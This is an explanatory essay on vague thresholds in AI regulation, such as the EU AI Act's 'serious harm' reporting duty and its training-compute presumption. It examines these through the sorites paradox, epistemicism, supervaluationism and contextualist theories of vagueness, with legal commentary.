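# Vague thresholds in AI regulation: how terms such as "serious harm" and compute cut-offs should be understood and applied

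## What makes a regulatory threshold vague?

A regulatory threshold is a condition at which a duty, ban or penalty begins to apply. Laws on artificial intelligence contain many thresholds. Some are ordinary words, such as "serious harm", and others are numbers, such as an amount of computation above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the ordinary facts are known. Philosophers have puzzled over such cases since the fourth century BC, and legal theorists disagree about what they mean for courts. They are a practical problem for an AI company, which has to work out whether it owes a regulator a report or a safety evaluation.

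The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains harm, compute and capability thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" to include any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to "serious harm to a person's health", and providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, or single steps of computer arithmetic) used to train it, exceeds 10^25. "High impact capabilities" is itself a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The Act defines it as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers also write capability thresholds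 into their own safety frameworks, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes as a possible route to industry consensus.

### Borderline cases and other kinds of doubt

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot about a medicine, follows its advice, and becomes too ill to work or look after herself for some number of days before recovering fully. The chatbot's provider must report the incident if it caused serious harm to her health. In the ordinary sense of the words, one day of incapacity is clearly not serious harm, and sixty days clearly is. Ten days is a borderline case. Two careful people may read her doctor's complete record of those ten days and still be unsure whether the harm was serious, even though they have nothing further to look up.

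(The ordinary sense matters here. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists temporary impairment of a body function, and any condition that requires hospitalisation, as examples of serious harm to health, so under that draft even one day might count.)

Much of the doubt about how a rule applies comes from sources other than borderline cases in this sense, such as missing facts. The provider may not know whether the user was ill for two days or for fifty, but a hospital record would settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with a boy who may or may not be obese. Nobody can tell by looking at him, so his mother calculates his body mass index, and if the result is unclear she consults a weight-for-height chart. He is a borderline case relative to each method that fails to settle the matter, but an absolute borderline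 case only if no possible method would settle it. People can also give up too early on a question that has an answer. Anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. An investigator who calls an incident borderline before collecting the medical evidence may be making the same mistake.

Measurement error is another source of doubt. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, developers must estimate their training compute to within a 30 percent margin. If the margin runs 30 percent either side of the estimate, a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 11.7 × 10^24, which is above the threshold, so the developer does not know which side the model is on. Better records would narrow the range, because the training run used a definite number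 of operations, but better measurement would not make "serious" more precise.

People often confuse vagueness with ambiguity. A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings, as "child" can mean someone's offspring, of any age, or a young person. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which she meant, but "child" in the sense of a young person is still vague, because some teenagers are neither clearly children nor clearly not. She cannot make the word mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A legislature can stipulate that meaning in a statute, but it is then giving the word a new, sharper sense for that statute, not discovering where childhood already ended.

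A term is general if it covers a wide range of things, whether or not it has borderline cases. "Child" covers both girls and boys, and "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers with no borderline cases. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes "the death of a person", which covers deaths from every cause and has few borderline cases, and "serious harm to a person's health", which is just as broad but has many. In everyday speech "vague" often means "too broad", and complaints about vague rules frequently confuse vagueness with generality.

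*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives "strictly necessary", "to the extent to which" and "at a minimum" as examples of fuzziness in the Act. "Strictly necessary" clearly has borderline cases, but "at a minimum" sets a floor and leaves open what can be added to it, and it is hard to see what a borderline case of that would be. The paper also describes fuzzy statements as true or false to a certain degree, which assumes one contested theory of borderline cases. In *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, the legal philosopher Alex Silk more carefully uses "borderline case" only as a label for the familiar hesitation over whether a term applies. People who disagree about the source of that hesitation can then still agree on the examples.

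A term can still be vague after it has been defined. In the evaluation sessions of *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), people classifying AI systems under the Act struggled with several of its terms, partly because definitions were missing or unclear. The study recommends more clarifications and practical examples. But even people who had the correct legal definition found it hard to apply to particular uses, which the study attributes to the definition's vagueness and the lack of precedents. The definition of "high-impact capabilities" also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced" and how close a result must be to theirs to count as matching.

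Specifying a comparison group does little to remove the vagueness. "Tall" means different heights for different groups, and "serious" may well mean something different for a newborn and for a healthy adult. But borderline cases remain within each group. Ten days of incapacity, for example, is borderline for a healthy forty-year-old. A regulator that added a middle category of "possibly serious" harm, with a lighter duty attached, would still have to decide whether it starts at four days, five or some other point, because the borderline zone has blurred edges too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though a few think it is an illusion.

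### The argument, hour by hour

Borderline cases are a serious problem mainly because they support an argument with an absurd conclusion. The argument is that one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that is not a heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. It is called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that it is usually credited to the philosopher Eubulides.

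The argument requires a series of cases ordered along one dimension relevant to the word. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not apply at the other. We can build such a series from the case of the chatbot user by varying only the length of her incapacity, from 24 hours to 1,440 hours (sixty days), while her symptoms, age and full recovery stay the same.

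1. Incapacity lasting 24 hours is not serious harm to health.
2. For any number n, if incapacity lasting n hours is not serious harm to health, then incapacity lasting n + 1 hours is not serious harm to health.
3. So incapacity lasting 25 hours is not serious harm to health (from 1 and 2).
4. So incapacity lasting 26 hours is not serious harm to health (from 3 and 2).
5. So, after 1,416 uses of premise 2 in all, incapacity lasting 1,440 hours is not serious harm to health.
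6. So, since premise 2 has no upper limit, a provider never has to report an incapacity of this kind, however long it lasts.

Premise 1 is true. Premise 2 also seems true, because it seems hard to believe that a single hour, somewhere in the second week of an illness, could turn harm that is not serious into serious harm. Each step follows from the ones before it, yet the conclusion is false.

The argument also works in reverse. If sixty days of incapacity is serious harm, and taking one hour off never makes serious harm stop being serious, then one day is serious harm, and so is one hour. If a legal system accepted the first argument, nobody could ever breach the reporting duty, and if it accepted the reverse argument, providers would have to report harm as minor as an upset stomach. It cannot accept both, because together they make the same incident reportable and not reportable.

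Unlike a philosopher, an official cannot leave the question open. Suppose she has 1,417 files, identical except that the incapacity in each lasted one hour longer than in the file before. She must mark every file "report" or "no report", and she has a duty to treat like cases alike. If she starts with "no report" and gives each file the same answer as the one before, she gives the wrong answer at sixty days. If she switches partway through, the provider in the file where she switched can fairly ask why one hour made the difference. Philosophers call this version of the problem the forced march. Real officials never face the whole series, but they do face single cases from the middle of it. Providers face them sooner, because under Article 73 of the Act the provider of a high-risk system normally has at most 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it.

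The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott gives a legal version of the sorites paradox in *Law and Language*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose driving on bald tyres counts as careless driving, and the law sets no minimum tread depth. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber does not make a tyre bald. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can break the rule by driving on bald tyres.

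Considering a rule's purpose does not seem to remove the vagueness of a term like "serious harm". Lawmakers rarely use plain descriptive words such as "bald". They use evaluative terms, such as "careless", "reasonable" and arguably "serious harm", which require the reader to work out what the rule is for and apply it in that light. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin claimed that such abstract terms are not vague at all. Endicott grants that a careless-driving rule calls for this kind of reasoning, but answers that the reasoning does not separate one tyre in the series from the next. The same seems true of the chatbot case. The purpose of incident reporting is largely to give authorities early warning of dangerous systems, which is a reason to report sixty days of incapacity and to leave out a single day, but not a reason to treat 240 hours differently from 241.

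Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, notes that writers on practical questions often use sorites arguments to show that a word has borderline cases. This is a good test for vagueness but a poor definition of it, because most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, and "serious" will still have borderline cases after someone finds that mistake.

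### Bright lines, standards and proxies

Lawmakers can block the argument by writing a number into the rule. If providers had to report any incapacity of more than 240 hours, premise 2 would have an obvious counterexample, because 240 hours would not trigger the duty and 241 hours would. People might think the number a bad one, but nobody would be puzzled by where the line falls. A rule like this, whose trigger an official can check with little judgement, is a bright-line rule, while a rule whose trigger needs case-by-case judgement is a standard.

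Endicott contrasts a speed limit, which is a bright-line rule, with the ban on careless driving, which is a standard. Highway law typically contains both because people drive badly in too many different ways for any single measurement to catch them. The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. Even the 240-hour rule would require some judgment, since "incapacity" is itself vague. For example, someone would have to decide whether the hours count on a day when the user could cook a meal but could not go to work.

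Numerical thresholds have another drawback. Legislatures often cannot count what they care about, so they count a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the real concern. European lawmakers were worried about what the most capable models might do, and they used training compute as a proxy for that. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, calls it the best proxy available before a model's release. Developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

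Training compute nonetheless tracks capability and risk only loosely. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms keep delivering more capability for less compute. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says it is an even weaker guide to risk, because it leaves out how widely people distribute and use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing thresholds ignore inference, the computation a model performs while answering, although extra inference can raise a model to frontier capability while its training compute stays below the threshold.

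A compute threshold can be set at the wrong number, or measure the wrong thing, without being vague. A model that has used 5 × 10^24 FLOP is clearly below a threshold of 10^25, even if it turns out to be dangerous. The term "serious harm", by contrast, names what lawmakers care about but is vague because it does not specify exactly where serious harm starts.

Article 51 combines the two approaches. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", a vague term. A model below the threshold can also qualify if evaluation shows that it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore gives regulators a quick way to apply the vague term, but arguments about models near the frontier can still depend on what the term means.

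Premise 2 is a problem again whenever applying a rule depends on what its words mean. Almost everyone agrees that the premise cannot be true as it stands, because it implies that if a day in bed is not serious harm, neither is two months of incapacity. But in standard logic, denying it means accepting that for some number n, n hours of incapacity is not serious harm and n + 1 hours is. There are two opposing accounts of vague words. According to the epistemic account, or epistemicism, vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know, so the user's incapacity becomes serious harm at a particular hour. According to the indeterminacy account, the meaning of a vague word leaves some cases undecided, so there is no hidden boundary to know.

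## Could there be an exact but unknowable point at which harm becomes serious?

If the epistemic account is right, one of the official's 1,417 files is the first in which the chatbot user suffered serious harm, though nobody can tell which. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) is the best-known defence of this view. Roy Sorensen had already argued for unknowable boundaries in *Blindspots* (1988).

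Most people find the view incredible at first. A review of *Vagueness and Contradiction*, a later book by Sorensen, mentions that the view implies that childhood has a last second and that there was a first second at which Buddha was fat. Epistemicists accept these consequences mainly because they think denying them causes worse problems.

### The cost of saying that a case has no answer

The main argument concerns bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Williamson argues that it is contradictory to say that a statement such as "Ten days of this incapacity is serious harm" is neither. *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation* (Hunt, 2016) sets out Williamson's argument using a woman who wades a little way towards a drowning child and turns back, so that it is unclear whether she gave "reasonable assistance". For the ten days of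 incapacity, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the sentence is neither true nor false.
2. The sentence is true if and only if ten days of this incapacity is serious harm. It is false if and only if ten days of this incapacity is not serious harm.
3. Since the sentence is not true, ten days is not serious harm (from 1 and 2).
4. Since the sentence is not false, it is not the case that ten days is not serious harm (from 1 and 2).
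5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 1 is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to every file, so the harm in each one is either serious or not. It is not serious in the first file but is serious in the last, so there must be an earliest file in which it is serious.

Line 2 looks obviously true, but a critic can dispute how the argument uses it. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, points out that if a sentence is neither true nor false, then the claim that it is true is false, so the sentence and the claim differ in status. Line 2 then guarantees only that whenever one of them is true, so is the other, which is too weak to support lines 3 and 4. The drawback of this reply is that "ten days is serious harm" and "it is true that ten days is serious harm" no longer express the same thought, although they seem to. Wright sees no clear incoherence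 in accepting this. He also thinks that people who believe in undecided cases should not have described them as neither true nor false.

Williamson's view preserves classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, along with the link between truth and assertion in line 2. Officials rely on this logic when they reason that either the harm was serious and the provider must report it, or it was not and no report is due. Williamson concludes that either classical logic fails, the link in line 2 fails, or vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Iacona argues in *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing* that one can keep both the logic and the link without treating vagueness as ignorance.

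Sorensen tries to show that the alternative to sharp boundaries is incoherent. Suppose that one hour never makes the difference between harm that is serious and harm that is not. Since 24 hours is not serious harm and 1,440 hours is, a difference of 1,416 hours can make harm serious. But 1,439 hours must also be serious harm, or else the final hour would have made the difference. So a difference of 1,415 hours is also enough. Repeating this reasoning eventually shows that one hour is enough, which contradicts the supposition. Wright tightens the reasoning and accepts it, but he thinks it doesn't refute people who deny that there is an exact boundary, because they can do so without claiming that one hour never makes the difference.

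Another of Sorensen's arguments involves clones. Suppose two identical users fall ill in exactly the same way, one a second before the other. A process that starts earlier and runs at the same rate must, it seems, finish earlier. So at some moment the first user's harm is serious and the second's is not, although their illnesses differ by only one second. Wright replies that this principle holds only when the finish is at least as precise as the start. A race has a precise finish, but the dispute is about whether "becoming seriously harmed" has one.

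If Wright is correct, nobody has to accept hidden boundaries because of these arguments. Williamson's fallback is that classical logic is so much simpler, more powerful and more successful than its rivals that it would be sensible to keep it even if nobody could fault the objections to it. That seems a reasonable way to choose between theories, but it makes the case for epistemicism depend on a comparison with its rivals, so a good enough rival would defeat it.

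### How use could fix a boundary

No legislature or dictionary has chosen an hour at which incapacity becomes serious harm. Williamson explains how there could still be such an hour by starting from the ordinary idea that words get their meanings from how people use them. Doctors, patients, journalists and judges call some illnesses serious and others not, and they disagree about many. On his view, this whole pattern of use fixes an exact boundary, although no speaker intended it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson compares the result to a long-range weather forecast. Next month's weather depends on what the air is doing today, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out.

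Small differences in how people use the word "serious" could also move the boundary. If a few thousand more people had described a week in bed as "serious", the threshold might have been slightly lower, perhaps 236 hours instead of 240, and nobody would have noticed. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, gives the example of "bald". If people had used the word slightly differently, it would have expressed a slightly more demanding standard, and "Jack is bald" could have been false even though Jack had the same amount of hair.

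The meanings of some words are harder to shift. Hunt describes Williamson's example of "gold". The word would still mean the element with atomic number 79 if people began to mistake fool's gold for gold a little more often, because a natural division fixes its meaning. There seems to be no such division between a ninth and a tenth day of illness.

### Why nobody could find the boundary

Williamson argues that even a very careful person could not discover an exact boundary, because knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock does not know the time, because she could easily have been wrong. Williamson applies the same requirement to the meaning of a word.

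Suppose incapacity is serious harm exactly when it lasts more than *b* hours. This boundary could easily have been slightly higher or lower if people had used the term "serious harm" differently, in ways too small for anyone to notice. Let *m* be the largest number of hours by which it could easily have differed from *b* in this way, in either direction.

1. Suppose that incapacity lasting *n* hours is serious harm, so that *n* is greater than *b*, and that a careful doctor judges it to be serious.
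2. People could easily have used "serious" slightly differently, so that the boundary was at *b* + *m*.
3. The doctor would not have noticed the difference, so she would still have called the harm serious.
4. If *n* is no greater than *b* + *m*, what she said would then have been false.
5. A person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong in this way.
6. So the doctor knows that *n* hours is serious harm only if *n* is greater than *b* + *m*.

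By the same reasoning, she knows that *n* hours is not serious harm only if *n* is no greater than *b* − *m*.

The patient's illness is the same throughout this test for knowledge, and only the meaning of "serious" varies. Williamson acknowledges that most philosophers who use such tests keep the statement fixed and vary the facts, but he says that mathematics gives an independent reason to vary meanings as well. A true theorem could not have been false, so varying the facts would never show that someone who believes it was merely lucky to be right.

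Suppose now that use fixes the boundary at 240 hours but could easily have fixed it up to 72 hours either way. Both figures are invented, and on the epistemic account nobody could know the real ones. The boundary could then easily have been anywhere from 168 to 312 hours, with these results:

| Length of incapacity | Is it serious harm? | Can anyone know? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 168 hours | No | Yes |
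| 169 to 240 hours | No | No |
| 241 to 312 hours | Yes | No |
| 313 to 1,440 hours | Yes | Yes |

A provider can therefore know that one week of incapacity is not serious harm and that two weeks is. If the cut-off lies between ten and eleven days, then a user who was ill for ten days did not suffer serious harm and one who was ill for eleven days did, but nobody could know either of these things. A second medical opinion would not help, because the doctors already agree about how ill the user was.

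The example also suggests why premise 2 of the sorites argument is so tempting. The boundary could easily have been at any of 145 whole hours, so if these hours are equally likely, each has less than a 1 percent chance of being the boundary. People naturally treat such a small chance as zero, even though one of the hours must be the boundary.

Nobody can find the edges of the borderline zone either. The doctor would need a second margin on top of the first to know that she knows the harm is serious. If the second margin is also 72 hours, she would have to wait until the incapacity had lasted more than 384 hours, or sixteen days. Williamson's explanation predicts this kind of higher-order vagueness, and he counts that in its favour in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* (1997).

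Wright finds several gaps in the explanation. One is that it doesn't explain why we cannot rule out many of the wrong answers close to the boundary. If the boundary is at 240 hours, it is not at 200, yet nobody can know that. This is a good objection to a margin of a single step in the series, which is what Wright has in mind. A margin of 72 hours seems to answer it, because the boundary could easily have been at 200 hours.

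It is harder to explain why nobody could invent a better method. Wright imagines a row of canes, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the last. He cannot tell by eye which is the last one under six feet, but he can measure them. Williamson can reply that no instrument measures meaning as a ruler measures length. But if the difficulty is only that the pattern of use is too complicated, someone with far greater powers might overcome it. The *Review of Roy Sorensen, "Vagueness and Contradiction"* explains Sorensen's later, more extreme view that the barrier is absolute and would stop even a perfectly discerning observer.

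Wright also notes that, besides not knowing where the boundary is, we have no idea what would justify a belief that it is at 240 hours and not 241. A margin for error on knowledge does not obviously explain this. *Williamson's master argument on vagueness* (2004) is harsher, contending that Williamson's argument fails to explain our ignorance and that its own principles undermine one of its premises.

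### Right answers in law

If the epistemic account is correct, every case that depends only on whether a vague word applies has a right answer. In the invented example, a provider must report the incident if its user was ill for eleven days, but not if the user was ill for ten (assuming that the statute uses "serious harm" in its ordinary sense). A judge could get either case wrong, and no medical expert, survey of usage or test could show that she had.

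Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends a similar conclusion about American law, arguing that vague rules may never leave a judge without a legally required outcome. Most legal scholars think they sometimes do. Capps adds the condition that the law must guide judges to the outcome as well as determine it. A rule telling someone to guess which number a random-number generator has picked determines a right answer, but nobody could use the rule to find it.

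A hidden boundary at 240 hours looks uncomfortably like the generator's number. Capps suggests that the law can require a judge to aim for the best length of prison term even if she cannot hope to hit it exactly. That reasoning works less well for a duty to report, because a prison term that is a month too long is still nearly right, while a provider that wrongly decides not to report has not met its duty even approximately.

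Dworkin also held that hard legal cases have right answers, but for a different reason. As Hunt explains, Dworkin thought a claim about the law is true if it follows from the principles of justice, fairness and due process that best justify the community's legal practice. He imagined a judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and intelligence and can work out what those principles require. Hunt compares Hercules with a figure from Williamson's book, an omniscient speaker who is asked about a series of gradually changing cases and at some point stops answering "no". Both know an answer that ordinary judges do not.

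The omniscient speaker knows where people's use of a word has set its boundary, whereas Hercules knows which decision the law's principles support, and he reaches it from the same legal and moral materials that ordinary judges have. A judge who follows Dworkin should therefore keep arguing about what incident reporting is for and what it would be fair to demand of providers. On Williamson's account, such arguments may be good reasons for a decision, but the judge will not learn from them which side of the boundary ten days is on.

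A person can accept either view without the other. Someone might think that "serious" has no exact boundary but legal principle still settles every case, or that the word has an exact boundary but legal principle sometimes gives a judge good reason to depart from it. Hunt concludes that the epistemic account is incomplete in law, because judges can be ignorant of moral considerations as well as of meanings. That seems right about judges, but it shows a limit on what the account covers and is only a weak objection to the account itself.

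### Could anything select a single hour?

The hardest objection to answer is that nothing in how people use "serious" seems to set the threshold at one particular hour rather than the one before or after. Wright asks what in our attitudes, intentions or habits could set the threshold for "tall" at exactly 5 feet 10 13/31 inches. He says that epistemicists cannot give even a rough answer, and he calls their view "a kind of semantic mysticism".

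Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, suspects that much of the resistance to an unknowable boundary comes from assuming that truths must be accessible to us. If a term's use fixes its meaning in a very complicated way, we should not expect to be able to say how. He also thinks that a statement is false by default if nothing makes it true. On that view, incapacity is not serious harm unless our use of the term "serious harm" makes it so, and the boundary is the point at which our use first does. This helps a little, since nobody has to place the boundary deliberately. But it leaves open how much use is enough, and "enough" would need an exact boundary too.

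The default also gives odd results when people leave a question open on purpose. Williamson imagines a new word, "dommal", whose inventors say that it applies to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal. They say nothing about cats, and he accepts that cats are therefore not dommals. Wright compares this to a hiring committee that decides to interview Jones and not to interview anyone without a PhD, and then adjourns. The committee has not thereby rejected Dr Smith. Legislators who choose the word "serious" because they do not want to pick a number look more like the committee, but according to the epistemic account they have still enacted an exact threshold. Adding "about" would not help them, because "about ten days" would also have exact limits.

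The epistemicist can insist that logic requires a sharp boundary, whatever fixes it. Wright agrees that if the arguments for sharp boundaries had worked, philosophers would have to look for a theory of meaning to match. The objection that no plausible mechanism fixes the boundary is therefore only as strong as his replies to those arguments. Those replies seem at least defensible, so the objection counts heavily against the epistemic account.

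### Boundaries and duties that nobody can discover

Another objection is that an unknowable boundary is useless, since officials cannot consult it and courts cannot use it to correct them. An epistemicist can agree, because the argument that such boundaries exist does not depend on their being useful. A lost Greek play, for example, had an exact number of lines, though nobody now knows the number or needs to.

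But we know what it would take to count the lines of the play: a surviving manuscript. We have no similar idea of what it would take to find the exact point at which harm becomes serious. Dorr, in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, illustrates the difference with a glass that is two-thirds full. People hesitate to say whether it is "pretty full", and they also hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but only the second hesitation feels like ignorance. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, argues that understanding a statement does not reveal whether it is true. This shows that we might be ignorant without feeling that we are, but it gives us no reason to think that we are ignorant.

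For lawyers, the more serious worry is that people would owe duties they cannot discover. The provider in the eleven-day case must report, but it could not have found this out. Epistemicists can reply that people's duties often depend on facts they do not know. A provider may have to report an incident before it learns how long the user was ill. But it could learn that from a hospital record, whereas it could not discover the exact point at which harm becomes serious. A better reply is that someone can breach a duty without deserving blame. A court could hold that the provider should have reported and still excuse it. Whether a penalty would be fair is a further question.

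Some philosophers would reject even a blameless duty of this kind, because they think a reason for action must be one that people can in some sense know about. In *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion*, Asgeirsson finds that principle plausible but argues that, given some further assumptions, it is inconsistent with the equally wide-reaching and plausible claim that officials may decide either way when the law's language leaves a case undecided. If he is right, people who believe in undecided cases cannot simply use the principle against epistemicists, because on those assumptions it conflicts with their own account of what judges may do.

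## Could borderline cases have no right answer?

On the indeterminacy account, the way people use "serious" makes sixty days of incapacity a serious harm and one day not, but it leaves ten days undecided. An official who cannot decide the ten-day case has therefore not overlooked anything. Defenders of this account avoid the hardest question for epistemicists, which is what could fix the boundary at one particular hour. But they must explain how anyone can reason about a statement that the language leaves undecided, and how to avoid the contradiction that Williamson derives from calling such a statement neither true nor false.

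### Truth on every way of drawing the line

The most influential version of the account is supervaluationism. Fine (1975) gave the classic case for it in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, and Rosanna Keefe later defended it at book length. Supervaluationists call the admissible ways of making a vague word exact its precisifications. One precisification of "serious harm" might count any incapacity of more than ten days as serious. A cut-off of one hour would not be admissible, because it would include harms that clearly are not serious. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

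Suppose for simplicity that there are only three acceptable ways to make "serious harm" precise: incapacity is serious if it lasts more than 3 days, more than 10 days, or more than 30 days.

| Length of incapacity | Serious with a 3-day cut-off? | With a 10-day cut-off? | With a 30-day cut-off? | "This is serious harm" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | No | No | No | False |
| 7 days | Yes | No | No | Neither true nor false |
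| 15 days | Yes | Yes | No | Neither true nor false |
| 60 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |

The sentence "Seven days is serious harm or it is not" is true on all three cut-offs, because its first half is true on the 3-day cut-off and its second half is true on the other two. Neither half is true on all three. Supervaluationists can therefore keep the law of excluded middle, the classical law that every sentence of the form "P or not P" is true, while denying that every sentence is true or false.

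This approach also gives the right results for comparisons. "If seven days is serious harm, so is fifteen" is true on every cut-off, because no cut-off includes the shorter illness and leaves out the longer one. The reverse, "If fifteen days is serious harm, so is seven", is false on the 10-day cut-off but true on some others, so it is neither true nor false overall.

Fine calls logical links of this kind between undecided sentences "penumbral connections". His main argument against simply adding a third value, "indefinite", to true and false is based on them. He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "The blob is red" and "The blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both colours. So the value of an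 "and" sentence can't be worked out from the values of its parts alone. It also depends on how people could make the words precise together.

Williamson's argument against undecided cases relies on the principle that "Ten days is serious harm" is true if and only if ten days is serious harm. Supervaluationists can answer with a distinction Fine had already drawn between two notions of truth. If calling a sentence true merely repeats it, the principle holds, but "true" is then exactly as vague as "serious", and nobody should say that the sentence is neither true nor false. If "true" means "definitely the case", which Fine takes to be its ordinary meaning, the sentence is neither true nor false, but the principle fails, because harm can fall short of being definitely serious without being definitely not serious.

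This answer requires restricting some familiar forms of argument. On Fine's theory, anyone entitled to assert "Seven days is serious harm" is also entitled to assert "Seven days is definitely serious harm". But "If seven days is serious harm, it is definitely serious harm" is not true, because with the 3-day cut-off the first part holds and the second does not. So people cannot always suppose one thing, derive another from it, and conclude that if the first holds then so does the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other forms of argument that supervaluationists have to restrict for similar reasons. The restrictions matter only when the argument contains a word such as "definitely", so most everyday reasoning is unaffected.

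### A cut-off on no particular day

Each of the three precisifications has a last day on which the harm is not yet serious (the third, the tenth or the thirtieth). The sentence "For some number n, n days is not serious harm and n + 1 days is" is therefore true on all of them. This makes the second premise of the sorites argument false and blocks the paradox. But most people find the same sentence incredible when an epistemicist asserts it. If we ask a supervaluationist which day is the last one, she has to reply that no answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a worry about honesty, since she asserts that there is a threshold and then adds that she does not mean there really is one.

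Fine replies that the existence of such a number does not make the word precise. Which number it is depends on the precisification, and so does which half of "serious or not serious" is true. He compares this with ambiguity. If John has gone fishing, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place that keeps money, even though "John went to the bank" is true only on the first meaning.

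Critics answer that logicians settle what an ambiguous sentence means before they apply logic to it, so a sentence is not true just because it would be true on each of its meanings. Fine accepts that vagueness differs from ordinary ambiguity. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures printed on top of one another, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it. But this does not resolve the worry about "there is". If I promise to lend you one of my three umbrellas, I owe you an umbrella, although there is no particular umbrella that I owe you. The sentence "There is an umbrella that I owe you" is then false in ordinary English, while the matching sentence about thresholds is supposed to be true.

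A supervaluationist can still distinguish her view from the epistemicist's by saying that there is definitely a cut-off day, but no particular day is definitely the cut-off. This will do little to satisfy people who rejected epistemicism because they could not believe in a last harmless day. It should satisfy those who rejected it because nothing in our use of "serious" could select that day, since Fine's view doesn't require anything to select it.

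### Gaps that speakers may fill

Scott Soames thinks the rules for using a vague word have gaps, and he does not accept sentences of the form "P or not P" for borderline cases. In *Rejecting Excluded Middle* (2017), he notes that people who accept every sentence of that form typically assume the rules cover every case. They must then explain how ordinary usage could have produced distinctions that speakers cannot perceive.

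Soames (2003), in *Higher-Order Vagueness for Partially Defined Predicates*, illustrates this possibility with the word "blue". Children learn the word from samples that everyone calls blue and samples that everyone calls not blue. From these they pick up rules for when the word applies and when it does not. Because nearly all speakers have to agree on these rules in every setting, the rules don't cover some shades. Soames calls such a word partially defined. Even someone who knew every fact about the world outside language would have no grounds for calling one of these shades either blue or not blue.

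Speakers may settle a borderline case for the purposes of a conversation. If someone calls an undecided shade blue and the others accept it, "blue" then covers that shade, every bluer shade, and every shade that looks identical to it. In another conversation, people could just as properly call the same shade not blue.

Soames uses this to explain why nobody ever finds the line in a sorites series. His series uses coloured patches, but the official's files can work the same way if we assume that calling an illness serious commits her to calling one an hour shorter serious too. Suppose she marks the 240-hour file "report". Her standard now covers 239 hours as well, so the line lies between 239 and 238. Someone then puts those two files side by side and asks whether they differ. If she says the 239-hour illness was serious, her standard extends to 238 hours and the line moves again.

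On this view, people find the sorites premise tempting because they confuse two claims. The first, which Soames rejects, is that if an illness is serious, an illness one hour shorter is serious too. The second, which he thinks is roughly right for words that work like "blue", is that anyone who calls an illness serious is normally committed to calling a slightly shorter one serious. When the official eventually refuses to go further and takes back some of her earlier answers, she has not contradicted herself, because her standard has changed.

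Contextualist theories hold that what a vague word applies to shifts with the situation, and they have some experimental support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prediction by Diana Raffman about people who judge a series of patches running from blue to green. Once they switch to "green" and go back through the series, they should call some patches "green" that they had earlier called "blue". Raffman and two psychologists tested this and found the effect. It is good evidence about how people classify things, but an epistemicist could accept it too, since people might waver like this near a boundary they cannot find.

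Stewart Shapiro, another contextualist, holds that a competent speaker's judgment can make a borderline statement true, provided the audience does not resist. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, argues that courts have a more lasting version of this power over vague statutes. He imagines a town that forbids schoolchildren to accept lifts from strangers. A girl accepts one from an old lady she has nodded to in the street but never spoken to. Knowing every fact about the lift would not settle whether the lady was a stranger. If the highest court rules that she was not, on the grounds that the council was worried about assaults, it makes the law more definite.

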